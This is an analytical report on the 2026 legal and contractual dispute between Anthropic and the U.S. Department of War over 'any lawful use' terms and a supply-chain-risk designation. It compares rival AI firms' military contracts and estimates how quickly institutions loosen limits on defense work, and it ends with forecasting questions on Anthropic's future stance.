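The $200 million was a ceiling, and Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. If Google's contract ran equally long, it was worth no more than 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. On the same assumption, OpenAI's contract was worth 1% or less of its revenue, which it said in June 2025 had reached a yearly rate of $10 billion. Napalm was a similarly small part of Dow Chemical's business. The money may have mattered more to xAI, the youngest of the four.

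The contracts themselves therefore explain little, but much other business depends on good relations with the military. Civilian agencies, arms makers and the firms that serve them all buy AI models. In court, Anthropic estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion would be twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year.

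Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, because it was asking judges to stop the government. The estimate also assumed that the Pentagon could forbid its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted that it had no power to do so. In April 2026 a federal appeals court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", the trade news site MeriTalk reported.

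A company that considers refusing the Pentagon's terms has to weigh the risk of being punished beyond losing the contract. That risk can't explain why AI companies loosened their policies in 2024 and early 2025, since nobody had yet seen the Pentagon punish an AI company for refusing. It could explain why companies accepted broader terms in 2026.

### From a contract with limits to an ultimatum

The fullest chronology of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). She took most of the facts from documents that neither side contested.

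From March 2025 the military and intelligence agencies had their own version of Claude, with looser rules than the commercial one. By January 2026 the rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The rules had always excluded "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in writing, as Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

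In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts of contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

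On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract through which the department buys AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Another quarrel had begun a few days earlier, after American forces captured Venezuela's president. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later appeals ruling, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had expressed concern to Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had asked about reliability,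 law or morals. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs.

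Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no business working with the American military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

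The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here".

### What the two limits would have ruled out

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was mostly over who may permit such uses, though the two sides were further apart on surveillance than on weapons.

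The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It does not ban weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, but they must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment.

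Anthropic's limit was stricter, because it kept Claude out of such weapons entirely. But Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may become acceptable once they are reliable, and he objected because today's models are not. On weapons, then, both sides accepted roughly the same test of reliability but disagreed about who should apply it. Under the directive, Pentagon officials decide when a system is ready, and their superiors can rewrite the directive. With a contract term, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's agreement as well.

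Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a government agency could buy location records for a million Americans from a commercial data broker. A team of analysts could study a few hundred of them, but a model could write a profile of every one, including their doctors, churches and friends. If the purchase is lawful and no law forbids the profiling, an "any lawful use" term permits it. Whether people think a company should step in will depend on whether they trust Congress and the courts to catch up.

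### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In the published extract, OpenAI accepts all lawful purposes but adds that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on rules like Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so it may rule out few of these weapons.

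OpenAI amended the agreement after a backlash from customers and staff. The new wording forbids intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This goes beyond existing law, though the word "intentional" is open to interpretation. Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff on February 27, before the amendment and just after OpenAI had taken his customer.

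In late April, Google signed a deal for classified work that allows any lawful purpose and, according to Turner, has no binding limits. The War Department's list of eight companies followed on May 1. It did not include Anthropic, although Claude had been the first of the leading models to run on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

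Outsiders can compare these terms only in part, because by September 2026 The Intercept's lawsuit had made only one classified contract public, OpenAI's. They cannot tell whether all eight companies accepted the same wording or whether some obtained unannounced exceptions. The best-documented negotiation is the one that failed, because the government had to file its records, including emails, in court.

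### How the designation reaches other contractors

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the US military code, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about hidden flaws in imported technology, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. Under both, the exclusion also applies when other companies use the product in their work, so an arms maker that builds Claude into a military system has to remove it.

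Hegseth's social media post went much further than either law. An invented company, Marlow Avionics, illustrates the difference. It sells targeting software to the Air Force and navigation software to airlines.

| May Marlow use Claude... | Hegseth's post | Section 3252 | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the targeting software? | No | No | No |
| to write much of the targeting code? | No | Probably not | No |
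| to run its payroll? | No | Yes | Probably |
| inside the airline software? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status in late 2026 | Unlawful, judge ruled | Unlawful, judge ruled | In force |

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Marlow would therefore have to check its suppliers too, because one of them may have used Claude for a component.

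Many companies moved away from Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a non-weapons contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the government won on the 2018 law in September, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. When a ban's limits are unclear, avoiding everything it might cover can cost less than finding out what it does cover. European fund managers similarly avoided arms makers under rules that did not forbid investing in them.

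### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It could challenge the Section 3252 designation before a federal judge in San Francisco, but Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit appeals court to hear challenges under the 2018 law.

Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The two rulings concerned separate designations, and Lin's order stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the D.C. Circuit's ruling undid it. From April on, contractors had to keep Claude out of Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

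On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She read Section 3252 as a law against sabotage. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may secretly subvert a system, and she could not see how openly insisting on contract terms fits that description. The facts also counted against the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

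Lin also concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements. In his assessment, Michael blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked its rhetoric in his post. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the company. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

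The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny summarizes the reasoning:

- The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, so the government did not need to show bad intent. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
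- Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.
- Hegseth could make a clean break, and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude first.
- Anthropic should perhaps have had notice earlier, but it lost nothing, since it was able to object afterwards and Hegseth rejected its objections in June.
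- The department acted because Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion, which does not describe "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different meaning.

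Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the two statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. But the judges disagreed about the motive behind the same events. Michael's assessment supports both readings, because he listed Anthropic's refusal of the term and then its conduct in the press. The January order and the ultimatum suggest that refusing was enough to bring some penalty. The friendly email of March 4 suggests that the negotiators, at least, did not see the refusal as a security threat.

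For other companies, the motive matters most. If Lin is right, a supplier that quietly declines the term risks losing only the contract, but if the majority is right, even a polite refusal can get it excluded. The majority's definition also seems to fit every developer of a leading model, since they all train their models to decline some requests. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

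Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that suspected foreign terrorist organizations get more of a hearing than it did. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. Vincent reports that their main reason was that no other court can revisit the question, so the panel's reading now governs every defense contractor in the country.

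The court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still rule for either side.

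### Who should decide about lawful uses

The government's supporters argue that citizens elect the president and Congress but not the managers of AI companies. In their view, a vendor who forbids a use that the law permits and the commander-in-chief wants is overruling elected officials. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The majority in Washington agreed that the president and the secretary must weigh the competing risks.

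Vendors' limits can also cause practical problems for the military. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If a swarm of drones approached a ship faster than its crew could respond, and the only system able to stop it ran on Claude, the captain would not want to have to call Anthropic for permission. The vendor would also have a say in interpreting its limits, such as what counts as mass surveillance. If all eight suppliers on the May list had kept their own limits, officers would have to remember what each model may be used for.

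Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that stays inside critical systems while it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

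Anthropic's defenders reply that a lawful use may still be unsafe. It may be lawful to fly a helicopter in weather that its maker says it can't withstand, and nobody thinks the maker is usurping the president's powers by saying so. In January, Amodei likewise attributed the two limits to how Claude behaves and fails, not to a judgment on how the Pentagon runs its operations.

The comparison works for autonomous weapons but not for surveillance. Claude might be quite good at profiling a million people, and Anthropic's objection was partly moral. It told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Here Anthropic is closer to the universities that turned down military research, and it claims that a supplier may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. The government could still buy from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

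The government's argument about elections is strong enough to justify ending the contract. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Lin said so explicitly. Keeping Claude out of other companies' military work requires a further argument. The best one is that contractors can build Claude into a system several layers down, so that Anthropic's limits apply to operations whose commanders have never heard of those limits. Lin answered that Michael's assessment omitted this problem and that ordinary procurement rules offer ways to deal with subcontractors. Even so, excluding Claude from military systems addresses a military problem. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic would not have helped commanders any more than this narrower exclusion does.

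In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired officers, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, former judges and trade associations. The count is a weaker measure of opinion than it seems, because government lawyers were already making the opposing case. Several of these groups were also defending a supplier's right to refuse or to speak, which they could do without agreeing that the two limits were wise.

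### Whether the penalty worked

Anthropic still held to both limits in its October petition, despite the penalty. The penalty also did not end the government's interest in the company's products. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei met White House officials on April 17. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. A supplier apparently has some protection when the government badly wants its product, even if the government has called the supplier a danger.

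The effect on competitors is harder to judge. OpenAI signed within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, so it must have been negotiating before then, though the ultimatum had come three days earlier. Hegseth claimed that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If so, they needed no threat to accept the term. But OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported the two limits, and Google's executives watched what happened to Anthropic for two months before signing. Neither company has said that the designation influenced it.

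Trade associations that represent government contractors have been more open. They told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. After the September ruling, one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The associations had sided with Anthropic and had an interest in describing the harm as large, but their members' fear is still the most direct evidence that the penalty affected companies other than Anthropic.

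## How long the shifts took

OpenAI signed its classified agreement seven weeks after the Pentagon ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms. Allianz Global Investors relaxed its rules on arms makers 37 months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. OpenAI was negotiating with a customer in a hurry, while nobody had set Allianz Global Investors a deadline, so the gap doesn't show that technology companies change their stance faster than fund managers. The two figures also measure different things, the time to sign a contract and the time to relax a written exclusion.

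### Three measures of speed

- Lag = date of the first change − date of the trigger.
- Half-time = date by which half of the group has changed − date of the trigger.
- Hazard rate = number of changes ÷ institution-months at risk.

An institution is at risk while it could still make the change but hasn't. Ten universities that keep their bans for a year contribute 120 institution-months. A university that drops its ban at the end of March contributes three months that year and then leaves the count.

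How long a shift took depends on which event is counted as the trigger. Stanford ended classified research on campus 35 months after it admitted to a CIA-sponsored study, but only 15 days after protesters seized one of its laboratories.

The half-time depends on which institutions are counted. At the start of 2022, 67% of European Article 8 equity funds held no defense stocks. Fewer than a third of those had bought any by June 2025, so that group had not reached its half-time. Including the 33% that already held some brings the share to 54%, which would put the half-time at about 40 months after the invasion. In a group of four companies, the half-time is the date on which the second one changes its stance.

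The hazard rate can be calculated without identifying a trigger, and it accounts for institutions that don't change. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, used event history analysis, which estimates such rates, to study American states' decisions to start lotteries. The simple division above assumes that every institution has the same chance of changing in every month. That is often wrong, because the chance may depend on how long an institution has held out. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors*, which reanalyzes the lottery data, criticizes researchers who study the spread of policies for largely ignoring this.

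### The hazard rate for four AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their published limits on military use between January 10, 2024, and February 4, 2025. The table gives their months at risk, counted both from January 1, 2024, and from the date each company adopted its restriction.

| Company | Restriction adopted | Loosened | Months at risk from January 2024 | Months at risk from adoption |
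|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 (mid-year assumed) | January 10, 2024 | 0.3 | 30.3 |
| Anthropic | By September 15, 2023 | June 6, 2024 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Meta | July 18, 2023 | November 4, 2024 | 10.1 | 15.6 |
| Google | June 7, 2018 | February 4, 2025 | 13.1 | 79.9 |
| Total | | | 28.7 | 134.5 |
| Hazard rate | | | 4 ÷ 28.7 = 13.9% a month | 4 ÷ 134.5 = 3.0% a month |

Counting from adoption lowers the estimated chance that a company changes in a given month from 13.9% to 3.0%. The chance that it changes within a year falls from more than 80% to about 30%.

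Meta's date is the release of Llama 2, according to the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). OpenAI's date is the least certain, because Shoker remembers a complete ban when she joined in 2021 but doesn't say when it began. Any other date in 2021 would give a rate between 2.8% and 3.1%. The Anthropic text that took effect in September 2023 was already version 1.4, so that restriction may also be somewhat older, which would lower the rate a little further.

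January 2024 seems like a natural starting point only because OpenAI changed its policy that month. Starting there keeps all four changes but leaves out about 106 institution-months without a change, most of them Google's, so it overestimates how often institutions change their stance.

Even 3.0% is probably too high, since these four companies were chosen because they changed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and found that seven explicitly listed weapons among the prohibited uses. If three developers outside the four had such a rule and kept it throughout, they would add 39 institution-months to the period from January 2024, and the 13.9% would drop to 5.9%.

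Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 license. Their developers took on Meta's ban on military use along with the license, so counting each one as having separately decided against military work would be a mistake.

The calculation also counts Anthropic's narrow exception for intelligence analysis the same as Google's removal of its whole list. If one counts only the other three changes and extends Anthropic's time without a change to February 2025, the rate is 3 ÷ 142.5, or 2.1%.

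These figures are averages. The monthly rate probably rose in 2024, so that 3.0% combines a long quiet period with a short busy one. If the rate had been 3.0% throughout, the chance of seeing no changes in the 106 quiet institution-months would have been about 4%. The average is also imprecise because it rests on only four changes. Assuming a constant rate and independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 6.5% a month. The true uncertainty is larger because the companies shared a customer and followed one another's news, so their decisions were hardly independent.

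### Why a changelog is not enough

Calculating how long a shift took is mostly a matter of deciding what changed and when. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) includes a changelog of thirteen entries, from February 2021 to October 2025, and none mentions military use. The entry for January 10, 2024, the day OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare", describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A researcher who relied on the changelog would have recorded no change of stance.

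Outside trackers can also make the opposite error and record a change where there was none. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* monitors 59 AI platforms and more than 9,000 provisions in their terms. One entry, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), records a modified policy on February 27, 2026, but its summary describes the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk for refusing to modify its limits. A hazard rate that included this entry would count a refusal as a change. The date is also off, because Hegseth announced the designation on February 27 but signed it on March 3.

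ConductAtlas also lists a restructured Anthropic usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026. A researcher would have to compare the old and new texts to establish whether it changed any limit on military use, because a summary can miss such a change. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a memo for the public archive Open Terms Archive, Bai (2024) wrote that OpenAI's new universal rules had "integrated the preexisting restrictions", but The Intercept printed the old and new wording and showed that one restriction was gone.

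### The cases side by side

In the table, "away" means away from defense work and "toward" means toward it. The lag runs to the first lasting change.

| Case | Trigger | First change | Half or full change | Lag | Direction | Layer that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Work stoppage, March 1969 | Limit on weapons work, October 1969 | Full: Draper Laboratory independent, July 1973 | 7 months | Away | Stated rule, then practice |
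| Stanford | CIA study admitted, May 1966 | End of classified research on campus, April 1969 | Full: SRI independent, 1970 | 35 months | Away | Stated rule, then practice |
| Science Council of Japan | Defense research fund, 2015 | Statement, March 2017 | University applications reach their low, 2019 | About 2 years | Away | Stated rule |
| Google, Project Maven | Open letter, April 2018 | No renewal, June 2018 | Full: contract due to end, March 2019 | 8 weeks | Away | Contract, then stated rule |
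| Dutch universities | War in Gaza, October 2023 | Suspended agreements, spring 2025 | Not known | About 18 months | Away | Contracts with partners |
| Microsoft, Israeli unit | Newspaper report, August 2025 | Services cut, September 2025 | Same step | 7 weeks | Away | Practice |
| PFA | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Exclusions lifted, 2022 | Same step | Under 11 months | Toward | Stated rule |
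| Allianz Global Investors | Invasion of Ukraine | Two exclusions dropped, March 2025 | Most Article 8 funds at once | 37 months | Toward | Stated rule |
| Bavaria | Invasion of Ukraine | Ban on civil clauses, July 2024 | All universities covered at once | 29 months | Toward | Stated rule, by law |
| Japanese universities | Invasion and softer Council stance, 2022 | Applications rise, 2023 | Half of all applications, 2026 | About 1 year | Toward | Practice |
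| Four AI companies | No single trigger | OpenAI, January 2024 | Half: June 2024; full: February 2025 | Not defined | Toward | Stated rules and exceptions |
| OpenAI and Google, classified work | Pentagon order, January 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Full: Google, late April 2026 | 7 weeks | Toward | Contract |
| Norway's oil fund, nuclear arms makers | Parliament's review, November 2025 | None yet | Decision expected in 2027 | 13 months so far | Toward, if adopted | None yet |

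The AI companies changed their stance fastest, seven to eight weeks after the trigger in cases where the trigger is clear. Investors and universities mostly took one to three years. The hazard rates follow the same order, as far as they can be computed. The share of Article 8 equity funds with no defense stocks fell from 67% to 46% in about 42 months, a hazard rate of roughly 0.9% a month if the same funds stayed in the class and none that bought defense stocks sold them all again. More than 70 German universities and research institutions have had civil clauses. Even if ten had formally dropped theirs in the four years after the invasion, the rate would be only about 0.3% a month. The AI companies' rate is higher, at 3.0%, but their sample includes no company that held out.

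Much of the difference in how long the shifts took comes from the time before anyone formally opened the question. Allianz Global Investors waited about 31 months to start its review and finished it in about six. Microsoft opened its review 22 months into the war in Gaza and acted about six weeks later. Stanford's rules went nearly three years without much change, and then the senate and the trustees both acted within five weeks of the occupation. MIT's panel and governing body took about six months. Once an institution had formally taken up the question, it usually answered within half a year, whether it was a university, an investor or a software company.

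The slower cases are mostly institutions where many people had to agree. KPA Pension talked with stakeholders for a couple of years before it dropped its ban. Norway's government needs a majority in parliament, and will have spent more than a year on the oil fund's rules even if it decides early in 2027. At OpenAI, by contrast, a few executives could approve a new policy page.

Contract length matters more for leaving defense work than for starting it, because a company that wants military customers can sign a contract at any time. Google could let its Maven contract lapse, but its Nimbus contract didn't allow that. After its policy decision, MIT needed almost four years to separate from the Draper Laboratory, which had staff, buildings and a missile program.

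Legislation is slow, but it can change all the institutions it covers at once. Bavaria's law took 29 months and applied to all the state's universities. The EU's reform of its fund disclosure law isn't likely to take effect before late 2028.

### Whether restrictions come fast and fade slowly

A common view is that institutions adopt restrictions quickly after a scandal and then loosen them slowly. Google's case fits this pattern well. The company published its principles nine weeks after the open letter about Maven and kept its ban on weapons work for almost 80 months.

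But the nine weeks are how long Google took to respond to pressure, while the 80 months are how long the ban lasted, including years when few people asked Google to change it. A fair comparison would time both responses from a trigger. Google dropped the ban 15 weeks after President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and two weeks after President Trump's inauguration. If either was the trigger, Google dropped the ban about as quickly as it had adopted it.

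Other restrictions came slowly, taking between 18 and 35 months at Stanford, the Science Council of Japan and the Dutch universities. Some scandals led to no restriction, so they don't appear in a table of lags. Dow renewed its napalm contract, Microsoft kept its headset contract with the Army, and Google kept Nimbus and later signed the classified deal. Companies made concessions after a scandal in three cases: Maven, Microsoft's cutoff of the Israeli unit, and OpenAI's amended agreement in 2026. Timing only those three, and leaving out the four above, makes companies look quick to respond.

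The restrictions did not all fade slowly, either. Anthropic's lasted about nine months before the company made its exception, Meta's lasted 16 months, and OpenAI's lasted around 30. Google's principles are nearly the only case in the table where restrictions came fast and faded slowly.

### Whether loosening has sped up

More recent restrictions seem to last less time. Google's, adopted in 2018, lasted 80 months; OpenAI's, from 2021, lasted 30; Meta's, from July 2023, lasted 16; and Anthropic's, from September 2023, lasted nine.

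The newer restrictions lasted less time mostly because all four ended, or gained their first exception, within 13 months of one another. A 2023 restriction that will last seven years is still in force, so it can't be on the list.

Counting changes by calendar period avoids this problem. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) did something similar for American states, using the logic of event history analysis to compare how readily states adopted new policies in different periods. The four AI companies made no changes in the 106 institution-months before 2024 and four in the 29 that followed. Loosening sped up in the sense that a wave came after a quiet period, but one wave is not enough to tell whether the next would come sooner.

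There are too few older cases to tell whether institutions now loosen their limits on military work faster than they used to. The Vietnam-era institutions in the table all moved away from defense work. Ethical funds relaxed their military bans after the Cold War, but gradually and without a clear starting date. The Science Council of Japan kept its 1950 pledge for more than 70 years before softening its stance. OpenAI's 30 months looks much faster, but a national academy and a startup have little in common.

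Researchers who study American states have more data and still struggle to measure how fast policies are adopted. *Building a Better Speed Trap* criticizes studies of adoption speed for depending on careful case selection or only sorting policies into fast and slow, and it measures speed on a continuous scale instead. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication study using a large database of state policies, found that the effects of a policy's complexity and public salience on its speed differed substantially among the collections that make up the database. If the choice of collection matters in a database that large, the choice of cases matters far more in a table of thirteen, chosen because something interesting happened in most of them.

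Contracts provide the best evidence that the shifts have really sped up. In 2026, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within seven weeks of the order, and Google did so within about 15 weeks. The two companies had changed their published rules almost 13 months apart. But in 2026 the Pentagon had fixed the term it wanted and threatened a supplier that refused. That is a reason to expect fast decisions whenever the Pentagon pushes, but it doesn't show that companies' attitudes now change faster on their own.

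### What did not move

Several written rules survived because they were easy to keep. The ban on controversial weapons spread among funds even as they bought shares in arms makers. Meta's license still bans military use but exempts the American government. OpenAI's October 2025 policy still forbids weapons "development, procurement, or use", and it bars national security work without the company's "review and approval". By then OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract. Both companies allowed military work through exceptions and contracts, so they did not need to remove their bans.

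Anthropic, by contrast, has kept its two limits for more than nine months since the Pentagon's ultimatum, at a real cost. Article 9 funds, most of which still held no defense stocks in 2025, also gave up large gains. Many of the people these institutions depend on chose them partly for their stance. Clients picked an Article 9 fund over an ordinary one, and many of Anthropic's researchers joined because of its safety promises. The law or a signed contract also backed each institution's existing position, so someone had to act to change it.

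Dow and Microsoft stood by their military work. Dow's directors and Microsoft's chief executive defended it in public while critics were pressing them, and neither company lost enough staff or customers to make the position expensive.

These cases all fit the explanation that an institution keeps its position when its leaders believe in it and the people it most needs accept it. Google's 2018 pledge is a partial test. The pledge was popular with staff, but by 2025 the company's leaders no longer wanted it and staff had lost much of their influence, and the company dropped it. However, this explanation was built from known outcomes, so it fits them easily, and leaders' beliefs are hard to observe until someone tests them.

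Some of the apparent stability may also come from funds changing category. A manager who wanted more freedom to buy arms makers could have moved a fund from Article 9 to Article 8, and the remaining Article 9 funds would still have shown no change. In late 2022, 307 funds made that move for other reasons.

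## Forecasting where AI companies will stand

The question "Will Anthropic allow autonomous weapons?" could have different answers for the company's usage policy, its contracts and the military's use of Claude. Anthropic could keep forbidding these weapons in its usage policy and still sign a contract that permits them, much as OpenAI and Meta kept published bans but allowed military work through exceptions. The Pentagon could then hold that contract for years without putting Claude in a weapon. A forecaster needs a separate question for each of the three, with a deadline and a source that settles it.

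### Three questions instead of one

The questions below cover January 1 to December 31, 2027. They define fully autonomous weapons as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

| Layer | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Will Anthropic publish a policy, exception or statement that lets any customer use Claude to choose and attack targets in a fully autonomous weapon? | The text on Anthropic's website, compared with the usage policy of November 12, 2026 |
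| Contract term | Will Anthropic and the War Department sign an agreement for Claude that does not exclude this use? | The contract's text, if it becomes public by March 31, 2028; otherwise the question is void |
| Practice | Will an American fully autonomous weapon use Claude to choose a target and attack it? | A War Department statement, a court record, or matching reports from Reuters and the Associated Press, by the same date |

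Forecasters have to decide hard cases when they word their questions. In the drone-swarm trial of February 2026, an OpenAI model was meant only to turn spoken orders into digital ones. Shoker noticed that OpenAI later promised its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons, and she expected the company to allow its models to be used as parts of such systems. Under the questions above, a model that only passes on orders doesn't count. A forecaster who thinks it should count can change the wording, but only before the news comes in.

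Real questions about the dispute have had similar problems. Polymarket is a betting site where a share that pays $1 if an event happens sells for roughly the event's probability. The rules of its market *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* count any commercial agreement that lets Defense Department employees use Anthropic's models. A deal would count whether Anthropic kept both its limits or gave them up, so the price is weak evidence of Anthropic's stance. Traders could also have argued over whether the National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model counted, since the agency is part of the Pentagon.

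Another Polymarket question was about when the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation would end. Its rules counted final court rulings but not temporary blocks, so Judge Lin's suspension of the measures in March did not qualify. But the rules refer to a single designation, and the Pentagon had issued two, which had different results in court.

### One forecast in numbers

The hazard rate of 3.0% a month for four AI companies counts changes to published rules, so it fits the question about Anthropic's stated rule best. But it includes changes unrelated to weapons. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" but kept its ban on weapons, and Anthropic's 2024 exception covered intelligence analysis. Only Meta's and Google's changes made weapons work possible.

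A better-matched rate includes those two changes and a longer period in which the other two companies had not made such a change. OpenAI's policy still forbade weapons in October 2025, and Anthropic's limits still stood in early December 2026.

- Months at risk: OpenAI 51.9 + Anthropic 38.7 + Meta 15.6 + Google 79.9 = 186.1
- Monthly rate: 2 ÷ 186.1 = 1.1%
- Chance of a change within 12 months: about 12%

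The table adjusts this rate for Anthropic's particular circumstances and for events that might happen in 2027. Every number in it is an assumption. The factor for a possible event is an average weighted by probability. For example, if there is a 40% chance that a court ruling halves the rate, the factor is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The last column gives the final forecast if only the effect in that row is half as strong, so that 0.8 becomes 0.9.

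| Assumption | Chance in 2027 | Effect on the rate | Average factor | Forecast if halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused under threat | Has happened | × 0.5 | 0.50 | 12.0% |
| A court voids the remaining designation | 40% | × 0.5 | 0.80 | 9.1% |
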